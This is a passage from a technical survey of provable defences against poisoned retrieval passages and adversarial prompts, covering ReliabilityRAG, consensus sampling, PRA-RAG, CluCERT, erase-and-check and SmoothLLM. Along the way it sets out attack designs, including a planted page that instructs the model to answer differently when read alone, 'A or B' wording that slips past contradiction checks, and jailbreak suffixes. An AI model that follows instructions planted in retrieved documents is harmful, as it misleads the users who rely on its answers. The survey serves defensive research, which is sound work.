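Several later systems use parts of this design, mostly for other purposes. Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, also run the model on each document separately, plus once with no documents, and combine the predictions at every token. They aim for speed and reasoning across documents. Their rule compares each document's scores with those of the no-document run, uses the retriever's relevance scores, and can switch documents between tokens. One document could supply a year and another could continue from it, as a question such as "Who was president when climbers first reached the top of Everest?" requires. In RobustRAG, each group also continues from the same partial answer, but a fact found in only one passage can't get the highest total when the groups' predictions are added.

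The same freedom makes the rule a poor defence. If the rule selects a planted document, that document determines the token, and an attacker who can get a document retrieved may also be able to give it a high relevance score. The sum in RobustRAG is worse at combining facts because no single passage can determine the token.

Privacy researchers also need to limit how much one document can affect each token. *InvisibleInk* (2025) describes an earlier method by Amin and colleagues that averages the model's raw scores from B separate references, then draws a token at random to hide any single reference's contribution. Raw scores, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, so the method clips them to a maximum size C. If C is too small, the clipping distorts the scores and makes very unlikely tokens too probable. RobustRAG doesn't need C because it adds probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

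*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) relies more on the no-passage prediction. It runs the model with and without a marked portion of the input, then blends the two sets of probabilities so that the result stays within a fixed distance of the probabilities from the run without that portion. Thareja and colleagues designed the method for rewriting documents that contain personal details, and say it also mitigates prompt injection. An operator could mark all the retrieved passages as suspect, and the limit would then hold even if every passage were planted, whereas RobustRAG needs honest passages to outweigh the corrupted ones. But the same limit would apply to honest passages, which is similar to the problem with a high η.

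A limit on each token also becomes weak over a whole answer. If an attacker could raise each token's probability by at most 10%, the probability of a particular 100-token text could still rise by a factor of almost 14,000. The tree in RobustRAG has a similar problem, since the attacker's choices multiply as the answer gets longer.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, work with the probabilities of complete answers instead. They have k sources, of which at least s are safe and the rest may do anything, and nobody knows which are which. They intend the sources to be different models, but the mathematics only needs probability distributions, so one model reading ten passages separately would also do. The algorithm picks a source at random and draws an answer y from it. It then computes the probability that each source gives to y, and returns y with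 probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the algorithm rejects y, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it declines to answer. An answer that only one source finds likely has a low numerator, so it is rarely accepted. For any set of bad answers, the theorem guarantees that the chance of returning one is at most R times the average chance among the s sources least likely to produce one.

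Suppose one of ten passages is planted and always leads to an answer naming Mount Fuji, while the other nine lead to such an answer 0.1% of the time. Answering from a passage picked at random would name Mount Fuji about 10% of the time. With s = 9 and R = 5, consensus sampling does so at most 0.5% of the time. The method doesn't require defining a "bad" answer in advance, and its guarantee allows for random sampling, which RobustRAG's certificate excludes. However, the guarantee only limits a probability and doesn't produce a list of possible answers that a researcher could read and score.

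It also depends on the honest sources giving substantial probability to the same complete texts. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two safe sources out of three overlap by 0.2, so the chance of declining after R attempts is at most 0.9 to the power R. About 21 attempts bring this below 12%, but they also loosen the limit on bad answers to 21 times the safe sources' average. For long free text, the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, so the algorithm may decline nearly every time. Kalai and colleagues expect it to do better on tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas and factual identifications, where honest sources have fewer ways to word the same answer.

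## Selecting passages before the model answers

RobustRAG keeps the passages separate until the end. Some other defences read the passages separately, or use embeddings, only to decide which ones to trust. The model then reads the chosen passages together and writes its answer much as an undefended system would.

Selecting passages before the model answers gives more natural answers, but the proof then covers only which passages reach the model, or how far an attacker can shift a summary of them. It does not by itself show that the answer stays correct.

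### The largest set without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG, the defence by Shen and colleagues, gets a partial answer from each passage and drops the passages on which the model abstains, as RobustRAG does. A much smaller natural language inference (NLI) model then compares each pair of remaining partial answers and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If the NLI model puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, the system connects the two passages in a graph.

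The system then looks for the largest group of passages with no line between any two of them (a maximum independent set). This search takes exponential time in general, but ten passages have only 1,024 subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. If several groups tie for largest, the system takes the one whose members rank highest in the search results. The model receives the question and the passages in that group as a single prompt.

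Shen and colleagues give an example in which five sources answer the question of which smartphone sold best in the United States in 2023. The partial answers are "iPhone 14", "iPhone 14", "iPhone", "fakePhone" and "fakePhone", and the last two sources are planted. A vote that compares strings would tie "iPhone 14" with "fakePhone" at two each. But "iPhone" doesn't contradict "iPhone 14", so the three honest sources form the largest group without contradictions. If the NLI model misses the contradictions between the fifth source and the first two, sources 1, 2 and 5 also form a group of three, and the search ranking settles the tie in favour of 1, 2 and 3.

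Like RobustRAG with one passage per group, the method doesn't help with questions that need facts from two passages, because it will probably discard any passage that supplies only one of those facts.

### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem uses two error rates. Let ε₁ be the chance that the NLI model reports a contradiction between the answers from two honest passages, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a planted passage. Write h = k − b for the number of honest passages. The theorem requires b ≤ k/5 and, for some number θ between 0 and ½,

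ε₁ < θ/h and ε₂ < ((1 − θ)h − 1)/(e·h),

where e is about 2.718 and the second inequality must hold with a little to spare. The chance that the selected group contains a planted passage then shrinks exponentially as k grows, once k is "large enough".

The proof first shows that if false alarms are rare, the honest passages still contain a group of at least (1 − θ)h with no lines between them. It then shows that a planted passage can join a group that large only if the NLI model misses its contradictions with nearly every honest member, which is unlikely if the misses are independent.

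With ten passages and two of them planted, h is 8. A larger θ allows more false alarms but fewer misses:

| θ | Limit on false alarms (ε₁) | Limit on misses (ε₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0% | 32% |
| 0.065 | 0.8% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% | 23% |
| Near 0.5 | 6.25% | 14% |

Shen and colleagues cite accuracies for their NLI model of about 91% on an ordinary test set and 70.2% on an adversarial one, or error rates of about 9% and 30%. If ε₁ and ε₂ had these values, no choice of θ would satisfy the theorem, because a false-alarm rate of 9% is above every limit in the table, and a miss rate of 30% is acceptable only if false alarms stay below about 0.8%.

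The benchmarks are only a proxy. They score a three-way decision, so confusing "implies" with "neither" counts as an error even though it does no harm in this defence. Two short honest answers to one question are probably easier to compare than the benchmark's sentence pairs, so the real ε₁ may be well below 9%. The real ε₂ could be higher than the benchmark figure, because the adversarial test set wasn't written to defeat this defence. Shen and colleagues found that their NLI model rarely flags "A or B" as contradicting "A", so ε₂ is close to 1 against an attacker who uses that wording.

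The requirement that k be "large enough" is also hard to meet. In the appendix, one step of the proof needs k to be at least about 15 when θ is ¼. Another step bounds the chance of too many false alarms by exp(−θ(h − 1)/6), which is 75% for ten passages and θ = ¼. Bringing this bound below 5% takes about 91 passages. But the limit on ε₁ is θ/h, which tightens as passages are added. With 91 passages, the NLI model must raise false alarms on no more than 0.34% of honest pairs. The exact search for the largest group is also practical only up to about 20 passages.

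In addition, k counts only the relevant passages, because the system drops the others first. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 26% of the documents retrieved for their current-events questions contained the true answer word for word, compared with 31% for Natural Questions. If three of ten passages are relevant and the attacker plants one more, k is 4 and the theorem's guarantee does not cover any planted passages.

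### Errors that come together

The method does much better in the accompanying simulations than the theorem guarantees. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random contradiction graphs for each of several settings, with ε₁ = 5% and ε₂ = 20% or 40%. The chance that a planted passage got into a largest group stayed near zero up to about three planted passages out of ten, or seven out of twenty. So the method may still work at k = 10, even though the theorem's conditions aren't met there.

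However, both the proof and the simulations assume that the NLI model's errors are independent across pairs. If a planted passage has a 23% chance of getting past each of five honest ones, and the errors are independent, it gets past all five about 0.06% of the time. But honest answers to a factual question tend to be the same. If all five say "Everest" and the planted one says "Fuji", the NLI model compares the same two texts five times and gives the same verdict each time. The planted passage then gets past all five or none, so its chance of success is 23%.

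Such a passage would also be certain to be selected, because the system selects the largest group without contradictions, and a passage that contradicts nothing always makes a group larger. I think the central problem for the whole method is that the independence assumption is least plausible when the honest sources agree, which is the situation the defence relies on.

### From a clean selection to a certified answer

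Shen and colleagues also consider a perfect detector, with ε₁ = ε₂ = 0. The proof then needs only b < k/2. The honest passages have no lines between them, so they form a group of k − b. A group that contains a planted passage can't contain an honest one, so it has at most b members, fewer than k − b. The selected group is therefore exactly the set of honest passages.

This would be enough to certify a score. If an attacker replaces two of ten passages, the model always receives the remaining eight, and there are 45 possible sets of eight. A researcher could run the model on each set (plus 11 more, for attacks that replace one passage or none), score the answers, and take the lowest score as τ. Shen and colleagues stop at the selection and don't compute this score. With an imperfect detector, the same calculation would give a score that holds only with some probability.

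To be "perfect" in this sense, a detector would have to distinguish planted passages from honest ones. With ε₁ = 0, it must never find a contradiction between honest passages, even when one gives the height of Everest as 8,848 metres and another as 8,849. With ε₂ = 0, it must find a contradiction between every planted passage and every honest one, even if the planted passage yields "Everest" when the model reads it alone. A detector that judged every contradiction correctly would fail both requirements.

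An attacker could exploit the second case in practice. Suppose a planted page tells the model to answer "Everest" if it is the only document and "Fuji" otherwise. When the model reads the page alone, its answer agrees with the honest passages, so the system selects the page. The final prompt also contains other documents, so the model is now instructed to answer "Fuji". Nothing limits the page's influence at that stage, because the final prompt is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. RobustRAG's proofs do cover such a page, because its model reads each passage in isolation.

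Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes a document means the same thing alone as it does alongside other documents. They argue that an attack exploiting this assumption is less practical than it appears, because a document that causes a bad final answer must diverge from the honest sources and can therefore be detected. This argument seems wrong, because the NLI model compares only the partial answers, not the documents themselves. A document can diverge from the others by any amount if its partial answer is harmless.

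Passages can also mislead in combination, even when none of them contains an instruction. *TopoGuard* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) describes an attack that pairs two true statements, that Boeing has its main facilities in Seattle and that Seattle is a hub for drug trafficking. The statements don't contradict each other, but a model that reads both may connect Boeing with drugs. In a test with 50 such cases, Llama-3-8B produced the false association 34% of the time.

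Dahal and Xiong propose a filter for this attack that also builds a graph, but its lines connect similar sentences instead of contradictory ones. Sentences from an honest chain of evidence should be densely connected, while the attack should produce two loosely connected clusters. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of honest queries, their best variant caught 35% of the attacks built from HotpotQA but only 7% of those built from MuSiQue, a set of questions whose honest evidence often jumps between topics. Even a much better filter of this kind would have trouble when a question requires such a jump. Dahal and Xiong give a bound on the detection error but describe it as heuristic.

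### Sampling by search rank

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues add a sampling step. Each document gets a weight based on its search rank. The system draws two documents at random by weight, has the model answer from them, and repeats this 20 times. It then builds the contradiction graph from the 20 answers instead of the documents.

The attacker's budget is now a share η of the total weight. A draw of two documents is clean with probability (1 − η)², which is 0.81 if η = 0.1. In the experiments, the weights fall by 10% from each rank to the next, so with 50 documents the top one has a weight of about 0.10, more than the bottom 28 combined. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing by controlling the last few results, but is a serious threat if they control the first.

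With η = 0.1, Shen and colleagues calculate that the system gives a robust answer with probability at least 97.9%. That figure is the chance that at least half of the 20 draws are clean, so it assumes a final selection step that works whenever clean draws have a majority, and only the perfect detector provides this. The theorem for an imperfect detector applies only when at most one answer in five is contaminated, or four out of 20, and the chance of that is 67%.

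The test results were even worse. When the attacker controlled the top-ranked of 50 documents, almost exactly the calculated case, the planted document reached the final set for 61.4% of questions. It did so for 12.3% of questions from rank 25 and 0.8% from rank 50. Irrelevant documents probably explain part of the gap. If only a quarter of the honest weight belongs to relevant documents, many clean draws yield "I don't know" and drop out, so contaminated draws make up about 35% of the remaining answers instead of 19%.

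Rank-based sampling works very well if the search engine keeps the attacker's passages near the bottom of the list, and its guarantee depends on that low ranking.

### How the filter performed in tests

The main experiments used ten passages, one of them replaced by an instruction to give a wrong answer. A judging model marked the results. The figures for current events are percentages correct, and those for biographies are scores out of 100:

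| Model and task | Defence | No attack | Planted passage ranked 1st | Planted passage ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, current events | None | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B, current events | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, current events | None | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, current events | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini, biographies | None | 81 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
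| GPT-4o-mini, biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79 |

These results are impressive, especially for the biographies, where the defence barely lowers the score when there is no attack. RobustRAG's keyword method scored about 61 on the same task, presumably because its final model never reads the passages. ReliabilityRAG is also quick. On Mistral-7B, it raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, and the separate readings took most of the added time.

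But these accuracies were measured under particular attacks and are not certified scores. They also don't show how much of the protection comes from detecting contradictions. In one test, Shen and colleagues reversed each of the NLI model's verdicts with a set probability. They report that the defence was still much better than none at 50%, where the verdicts are random and carry no information about contradictions. With the planted passage ranked first, Mistral-7B still answered 55% of the current-events questions correctly, compared with 49% for the undefended system. With the passage ranked tenth, the scores were 51% and 12%.

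Something else must explain that. With ten answers and random lines, the largest group usually has about four members, so the model reads fewer passages and the planted one is often left out. Breaking ties by rank and removing irrelevant passages may also help. Reading a small, high-ranked selection might be a reasonable defence against a planted passage near the bottom of the list, but the theorem describes a different defence.

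Shen and colleagues tested one attack aimed at their method, the "A or B" wording. Using it in the top-ranked of 50 documents raised the share of questions for which the planted document was selected from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the final model mostly chose Everest when it read "Everest or Fuji" next to several passages that say "Everest". The wording that gets past the NLI model is too weak to mislead the final model. A document whose effect on a model changes when it is read alongside other documents wouldn't face this trade-off, but the experiments don't include one.

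### Center smoothing

*PRA-RAG* uses geometry to select passages. Its proof comes from *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021), a paper on certifying systems whose outputs are images, sets or other objects without a fixed list of labels. A majority vote doesn't work for these outputs because two of them are almost never identical. But if one can measure the distance between two outputs, one can look for a region that contains most of them.

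The procedure makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the system on them, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. A few outliers have no effect on this centre, whereas they could shift an average a long way.

Suppose that a ball of radius R around the original centre contains more than half of the outputs, even after any permitted attack. The new centre is the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the attacked outputs. The two balls must share an output, because one holds more than half and the other at least half. The new ball's radius is at most R, since the original ball also holds at least half. Both centres are therefore within R of the shared output, so they are at most 2R apart.

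Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. Any two outputs in the smallest ball are at most two radii apart, so a ball with twice the radius around any one of them covers the rest. The new ball's radius is therefore at most twice the minimum, and the final bound becomes R + 2R = 3R.

The remaining task is to find an R that survives the attack, and for Gaussian noise a known formula does this. If the attacker can change the input by as much as the noise's standard deviation, the ball must hold a little over 84% of the outputs before the attack to guarantee that it still holds more than half afterward. The method requires the change to be small compared with the noise. That is reasonable for the pixels of an image, but a planted passage can differ from the original in every word.

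### Balls around subsets of passages

*PRA-RAG* replaces the noise with subsets of passages. From k retrieved passages, it forms every subset of size n. It embeds each passage and joins the n embeddings in each subset end to end into one vector. The distance between two subsets is the angle between their vectors, in radians. The system chooses the subset with the smallest median distance to the others and averages the embeddings of its passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question. It then gives the model this average instead of the passages' text.

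An attacker who controls b passages can affect only the subsets that contain at least one of them. The method needs the untouched subsets to be a majority:

C(k − b, n) > ½ C(k, n).

For ten passages, the counts are:

| Corrupted passages (b) | Clean pairs, out of 45 | Clean triples, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 (80%) | 84 (70%) |
| 2 | 28 (62%) | 56 (47%) |
| 3 | 21 (47%) | 35 (29%) |

With pairs, the condition holds for two corrupted passages but fails for three, and with triples it fails for two. Each passage belongs to more subsets when n is larger, so increasing n reduces the number of corrupted passages the method can tolerate, as larger groups do in RobustRAG.

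To find the radius, the method assumes that the attacker spoils the most useful subsets. When the subsets are pairs and b = 2, the attacker can affect 17 of the 45 pairs. The ball must still hold a majority, 23 pairs, after losing 17, so it must start with 40. The certified bound is three times the radius of that ball.

This requirement makes the bound loose. The ball can leave out only five pairs, but each passage belongs to nine, so if even one honest passage is off-topic, the ball must be large enough to include some of that passage's pairs.

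The paper also reports bounds for cases that don't meet its own condition. One set of experiments used 20 passages, four of them poisoned, and subsets of three, four or five. Of the 1,140 possible subsets of three, 560 are clean, which is just under half, and the clean share is smaller for larger subsets. For subsets of three, the radius formula would require the distance to the 1,151st nearest subset, but there are only 1,140. (The experiments used samples of 200 to 600 subsets, but the proportions are the same.) The bounds printed for these cases therefore can't be certificates under the stated rule.

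### Does the proof need separable passages?

In its description of the attacker, *PRA-RAG* says the method doesn't assume a strict geometric separation between clean and poisoned passages. It calls the guarantee "distribution-free" and says that certification holds even when the embeddings of clean and poisoned passages are very close. But the appendix introduces a "geometric separability assumption", which it calls necessary. This assumption requires most clean subsets to lie within some ball and every subset with a poisoned passage to lie outside it by a positive margin.

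The two statements concern different conclusions, which the paper doesn't distinguish. The bound on how far the chosen vector can move requires only the count of clean subsets and the triangle inequality. Separability is needed to conclude that the chosen subset is clean. Without it, a planted passage could lie among the clean ones, and a subset containing it could have the smallest median distance.

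Separability is a strong assumption about an attacker. Someone could copy an honest encyclopaedia entry on Everest and change only the mountain's name and location. The copy would probably lie closer to the centre of the honest passages than some honest pages do. *PRA-RAG* shows that the poisoned texts in its experiments form a visibly different distribution, but those attacks weren't designed to avoid this defence.

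The theorem bounds the angle between two joined vectors, but the model receives a weighted average of the embeddings inside one of them, and the same bound doesn't directly apply to that average. Commercial models accept only text, so for them the system uses another language model, Llama3-8B, to turn the average back into words. The theorem doesn't cover that step either.

### High accuracy and a loose bound

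The abstract of *PRA-RAG* reports 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned. By default, the system retrieves eight passages and forms triples, so 20% rounds down to one planted passage.

The main results don't include that pair of numbers. The nearest are for Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. With the defence, it had 68% accuracy and 1% attack success under the PoisonedRAG attack, and 71% and 0% under another attack, CorruptRAG. Without a defence, it had 35% accuracy and 33% attack success under PoisonedRAG. The paper gives two figures, 71% and 63%, for the defended model's accuracy without an attack, so differences of a few points may not mean much. The drop in attack success is still large, and it extends to newer models. With GPT-5-mini on the same dataset, none of the four attacks succeeded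 more than 1% of the time.

The certified bounds are much weaker than the test results. Against PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO, the average bound was 1.37 radians (about 78 degrees) for Mistral-7B and 1.91 radians (about 109 degrees) for Vicuna-7B. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so the average bound for Vicuna-7B doesn't rule out an attack that replaces the chosen vector with an unrelated one. The low attack success in the tests must come from something the theorem doesn't capture.

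Even a much tighter bound would still allow the facts in a passage to change. As a rough model, suppose that a passage's embedding is the average of 100 word vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Changing one word leaves 99 in place, so the cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.99 and the angle is about 0.14 radians. That change could turn "Everest" into "Fuji", or "raised the permit fee" into "cut the permit fee". The certified bound for Mistral-7B is almost ten times as large as this angle.

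The bound on the shift guarantees a correct answer only if the model answers correctly from every vector within that bound. *PRA-RAG* does not prove this, and there is little reason to expect a proof for bounds this wide. Greedy decoding makes a proof even harder because a tiny change in the input can change the answer when two candidates have similar probabilities, such as 0.51 for "Everest" and 0.49 for "Fuji".

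## Guarantees against altered prompts

RobustRAG's proofs depend on the model being able to read each passage separately. If an attacker changes or adds words in the prompt itself, those words can't be isolated in the same way, because a single word like "highest" means little on its own. Researchers have instead looked for proofs that hold when an attacker controls a few words anywhere in the prompt. Most of these proofs protect a label, a filter's decision or the topic of an answer, all of which are easier to protect than the answer's content.

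### Voting over masked copies

Randomized smoothing for text makes many copies of an input, hides most of the words in each copy at random, and returns the label that a classifier gives most often. For example, to classify a 20-word hotel review as positive or negative, the system keeps four randomly chosen words in each copy and replaces the other 16 with a mask symbol.

An attacker who changes one word affects only the one in five copies that still show that word. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to models that rank search results, explains that heavy masking rarely leaves all of the attacker's words visible, and that a few of them are usually not enough to deceive the model. The proof uses the more cautious assumption that one visible changed word is enough to flip a copy's vote.

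Let the text have n words, of which each copy keeps s, and let the attacker change d. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s).

The winning label's share of the vote, p₁, can fall by at most Δ, and the runner-up's share, p₂, can rise by at most Δ. The label therefore still wins if p₁ − p₂ > 2Δ. This is the voting rule for replaced passages, with shares of copies instead of vote counts. The certified radius, measured in words, is the largest d that satisfies this inequality.

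If 90% of the copies of the hotel review vote "positive", the radius is two words:

| Words changed (d) | Copies that show a changed word (Δ) | "Positive" votes, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 2 | 37% | 53% |
| 3 | 51% | 39% |

A researcher could try all 4,845 ways to keep four words out of 20. Longer texts have far too many combinations to try, so the system estimates the shares from a random sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

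More masking gives a larger radius but leaves the classifier fewer words to use. *MaskPure* (2024) lists results for the masking method RanMASK on AG News, a set of news articles to be sorted by topic. With 90% of the words masked, accuracy was 91.1% and the median radius was five words. With 40% masked, accuracy was 96.2% and the median radius was one word. The rule above can't produce that last radius, because at 40% masking a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, which is enough to swing the vote even if every copy was classified correctly before the change.

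This method suits classifying news by topic because the clues to an article's topic are spread over many words. The question "What is the highest mountain?" has only five words, so keeping one in five would leave the model a single word to answer from. Even if the method kept more words, the model would word its answers differently from copy to copy, which would split the vote, as happens with free text in general.

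The radius also counts every changed word equally. Replacing "lovely" with either "pleasant" or "filthy" counts as one change. A radius of two therefore guarantees that the label stays positive even if the attacker's edits make the review negative.

### CluCERT

Text full of mask symbols is unlike a language model's usual input, so *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with near-synonyms instead. The system first has a language model rank the words by importance and drops the least important. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, keeping a random selection of words in each and replacing the others with synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote within it.

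The certificate uses a weaker condition, p₁ − p₂ > 2γΔ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. It represents the chance that a visible changed word really does change a copy's label. The smaller γ is, the larger the radius. Using GPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each dataset, Wang and colleagues report these average radii, in words:

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | School maths (GSM8K) |
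|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

These radii are modest, and the proof behind them has several gaps. One is the value of γ, which the theorem defines as the worst case over all permitted changes. Nobody can measure that worst case, so Wang and colleagues substitute p₁. They justify this by assuming that whether a copy shows a changed word is roughly independent of how the model labels it, but an attacker would pick words for which that assumption is false.

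Suppose the hotel review depends heavily on the word "lovely". The classifier labels every copy that shows the word positive, along with 60% of the others, so p₁ is 68%. With γ = 0.68 and one changed word, the formula gives a worst case of 68% − 0.68 × 20%, or about 54%, which is enough to certify the label. But an attacker who changes "lovely" to "filthy" could flip the label on every copy that shows the word, leaving only 48% positive.

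The synonyms are a more basic problem because the proof requires that hiding the attacker's word leaves a copy identical to one made from the original review. The formal definition ensures this by filling the gaps from the masked text alone, but a synonym lookup has to start from the hidden word. If "lovely" has become "filthy", the system may fill the gap with "dirty", and the attacker has then influenced a copy that the proof requires to be unaffected. SelfDenoise, the older method in the table, avoids this problem by having a language model fill the gaps from the visible words. CluCERT is about 6.8 times as fast, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead.

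CluCERT's maths results suggest that either the system ignores some of the numbers in a problem or the certificate is wrong. If a problem has Tom starting with 3 apples and buying 2 more, changing 3 to 7 is a one-word change, so a radius of one would mean that the system still answers 5 instead of 9. A good solver should therefore have a radius of zero on any problem where every number matters, but CluCERT's average is above one.

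The radius also applies to the shortened text, not to the user's original. Changing one word of the original might alter the importance ranking and so change several words of the shortened text. CluCERT's radii are better read as estimates than as proofs, but the method may well make a classifier more robust in practice. It had the lowest attack success rates of the methods compared, although one attack on the film reviews still succeeded 41.3% of the time.

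### Erase-and-check

Masking protects against changed words but not added ones, because the formula assumes that the text keeps its length. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, address attacks that add tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter that would normally catch it.

The defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt and then again after erasing the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system treats the prompt as harmful. Write F(P) = 1 if the filter flags the bare prompt P and 0 otherwise, and write E(P + α) for the verdict of erase-and-check on P followed by added tokens α. The theorem states that, over any collection of harmful prompts,

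average of E(P + α) ≥ average of F(P), whenever each α has at most d tokens.

The proof takes two lines:

1. Erasing exactly as many tokens as the attacker added leaves P, so P is among the versions that the filter checks.
2. If the filter flags P, then E(P + α) = 1, so E(P + α) ≥ F(P) for every prompt and therefore on average.

The same argument works with probabilities if the filter itself is random. The argument doesn't depend on the content of α, so it covers any added text, and it doesn't require an estimate of how fragile the attack is.

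A researcher can find the certified detection rate just by running the filter on unaltered harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 prompts from the AdvBench collection. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained for the task, caught all 120 of its test prompts. These rates don't depend on d, but a larger d, which allows for longer attacks, increases the running time and the number of harmless prompts that the system rejects.

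If the attacker can insert text elsewhere in the prompt, the system has to erase from everywhere too. For a 20-token input and at most six added tokens, the number of versions to check is:

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 tokens at the end | 7 |
| One block of up to 6 tokens, anywhere | 106 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens, anywhere | 60,460 |

For a prompt of n tokens, these numbers grow roughly as d, nd and nᵈ. With DistilBERT on one A100 graphics processor, checking for scattered tokens took an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt at d = 2, 4.59 seconds at d = 4 and 28 seconds at d = 6. For attacks that add tokens at the end, Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the versions. This caught more than 90% of those tested, but detection is no longer guaranteed, because the version equal to P may be skipped.

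Each extra version checked is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of versions and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions would produce a false alarm on 19% of harmless prompts. The measured rate was much lower, at 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT when up to 20 tokens were erased from the end. The errors are far from independent because the versions are nearly the same text. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts.

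However, ChatGPT wrote those harmless prompts, and prompts from real users may be harder to classify. Someone might ask, "Why should I never mix bleach with ammonia?" Erasing one word gives "Why should I mix bleach with ammonia?", which a filter could reasonably flag. A filter that flags everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without knowing how often the filter flags harmless prompts.

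The theorem also doesn't cover prompts that the filter misses in their bare form. With the 92% filter, an attacker can use a request from the other 8% without adding anything. Rewording a request creates a new bare prompt, which the filter may or may not catch.

The certificate covers only the filter's verdict on a prompt, not the text the model writes once the prompt passes. Erase-and-check also would not help against a planted passage about Mount Fuji. Erasing the passage leaves the harmless question "What is the highest mountain?", so the filter has nothing to flag.

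### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed SmoothLLM to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model write material it was trained to refuse. The defence works on the model's responses instead of filtering prompts. The researchers had noticed that jailbreaks ending in a computer-generated string of characters often fail if a few of those characters change.

The system makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model responds to every copy, and a judging function marks each response as objectionable or not. If more than half are objectionable, the system returns one of those; otherwise it returns one of the others. Suppose that each copy independently escapes the attack with probability α. The chance that the defence succeeds is then the chance that at least half of the copies escape:

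Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies and α = 0.8, this comes to about 0.994. The vote turns an 80% chance into near certainty, but it can also work the other way:

| Chance that one copy escapes (α) | Chance that the defence succeeds with ten copies |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 36.7% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% |
| 0.6 | 83.4% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% |

(The figure for 0.5 is above one half because a 5 to 5 tie counts as a success.)

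The guarantee therefore depends on α. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k characters of the added string change and succeeds if fewer do. Then α is the chance that at least k of the random changes fall in the string. In their tests with Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which 95 were the added string. Changing 10% of the characters means 16 changes, of which about nine fall in the string. If five are enough to break the attack, α is about 0.99.

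This makes the guarantee different in kind from the others discussed so far, which use a budget to limit how much the attacker can alter but leave the content open. The k-unstable condition restricts the content by ruling out any attack that still works after k typos, although an attacker is free to look for one. Robey and colleagues call the condition a simplifying assumption. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), gives the full proof and keeps the condition.

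A prompt written in ordinary sentences should tolerate typos fairly well, since its meaning survives them. Tests by Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* support this. On Vicuna-13B, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of a character-string attack from 94% to 7%, but that of an attack in ordinary language only from 84% to 66%.

It also made the model much less useful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, its win rate fell from 61.5% to 27.8%. Its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 47% to 24%. Some loss is to be expected, because the model is answering a prompt full of typos. Robey and colleagues reported a smaller loss when they changed fewer characters. For example, Llama 2's score on a multiple-choice test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

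Hase and colleagues propose adding noise to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens instead of changing characters. The model chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by a vote across ten noisy copies of the prompt, all continuing from the same text, and writes the rest without any defence. At one setting, this reduced the character-string attack's success rate to 9% and kept the AlpacaEval score at 57.7%. The token-by-token vote resembles RobustRAG's decoding method but doesn't isolate the attacker's words. They are in all ten copies, so there is no limit on how many votes they can change, and only experiments support the method.

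### Two attempts to weaken the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable condition directly and found that it doesn't hold. As they changed more characters, the attack success rate fell along a smooth curve and levelled off above zero. They therefore allow the attack to survive k or more changes with a probability of at most ε. If X is the number of changed characters that land in the attacker's string, then

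α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k).

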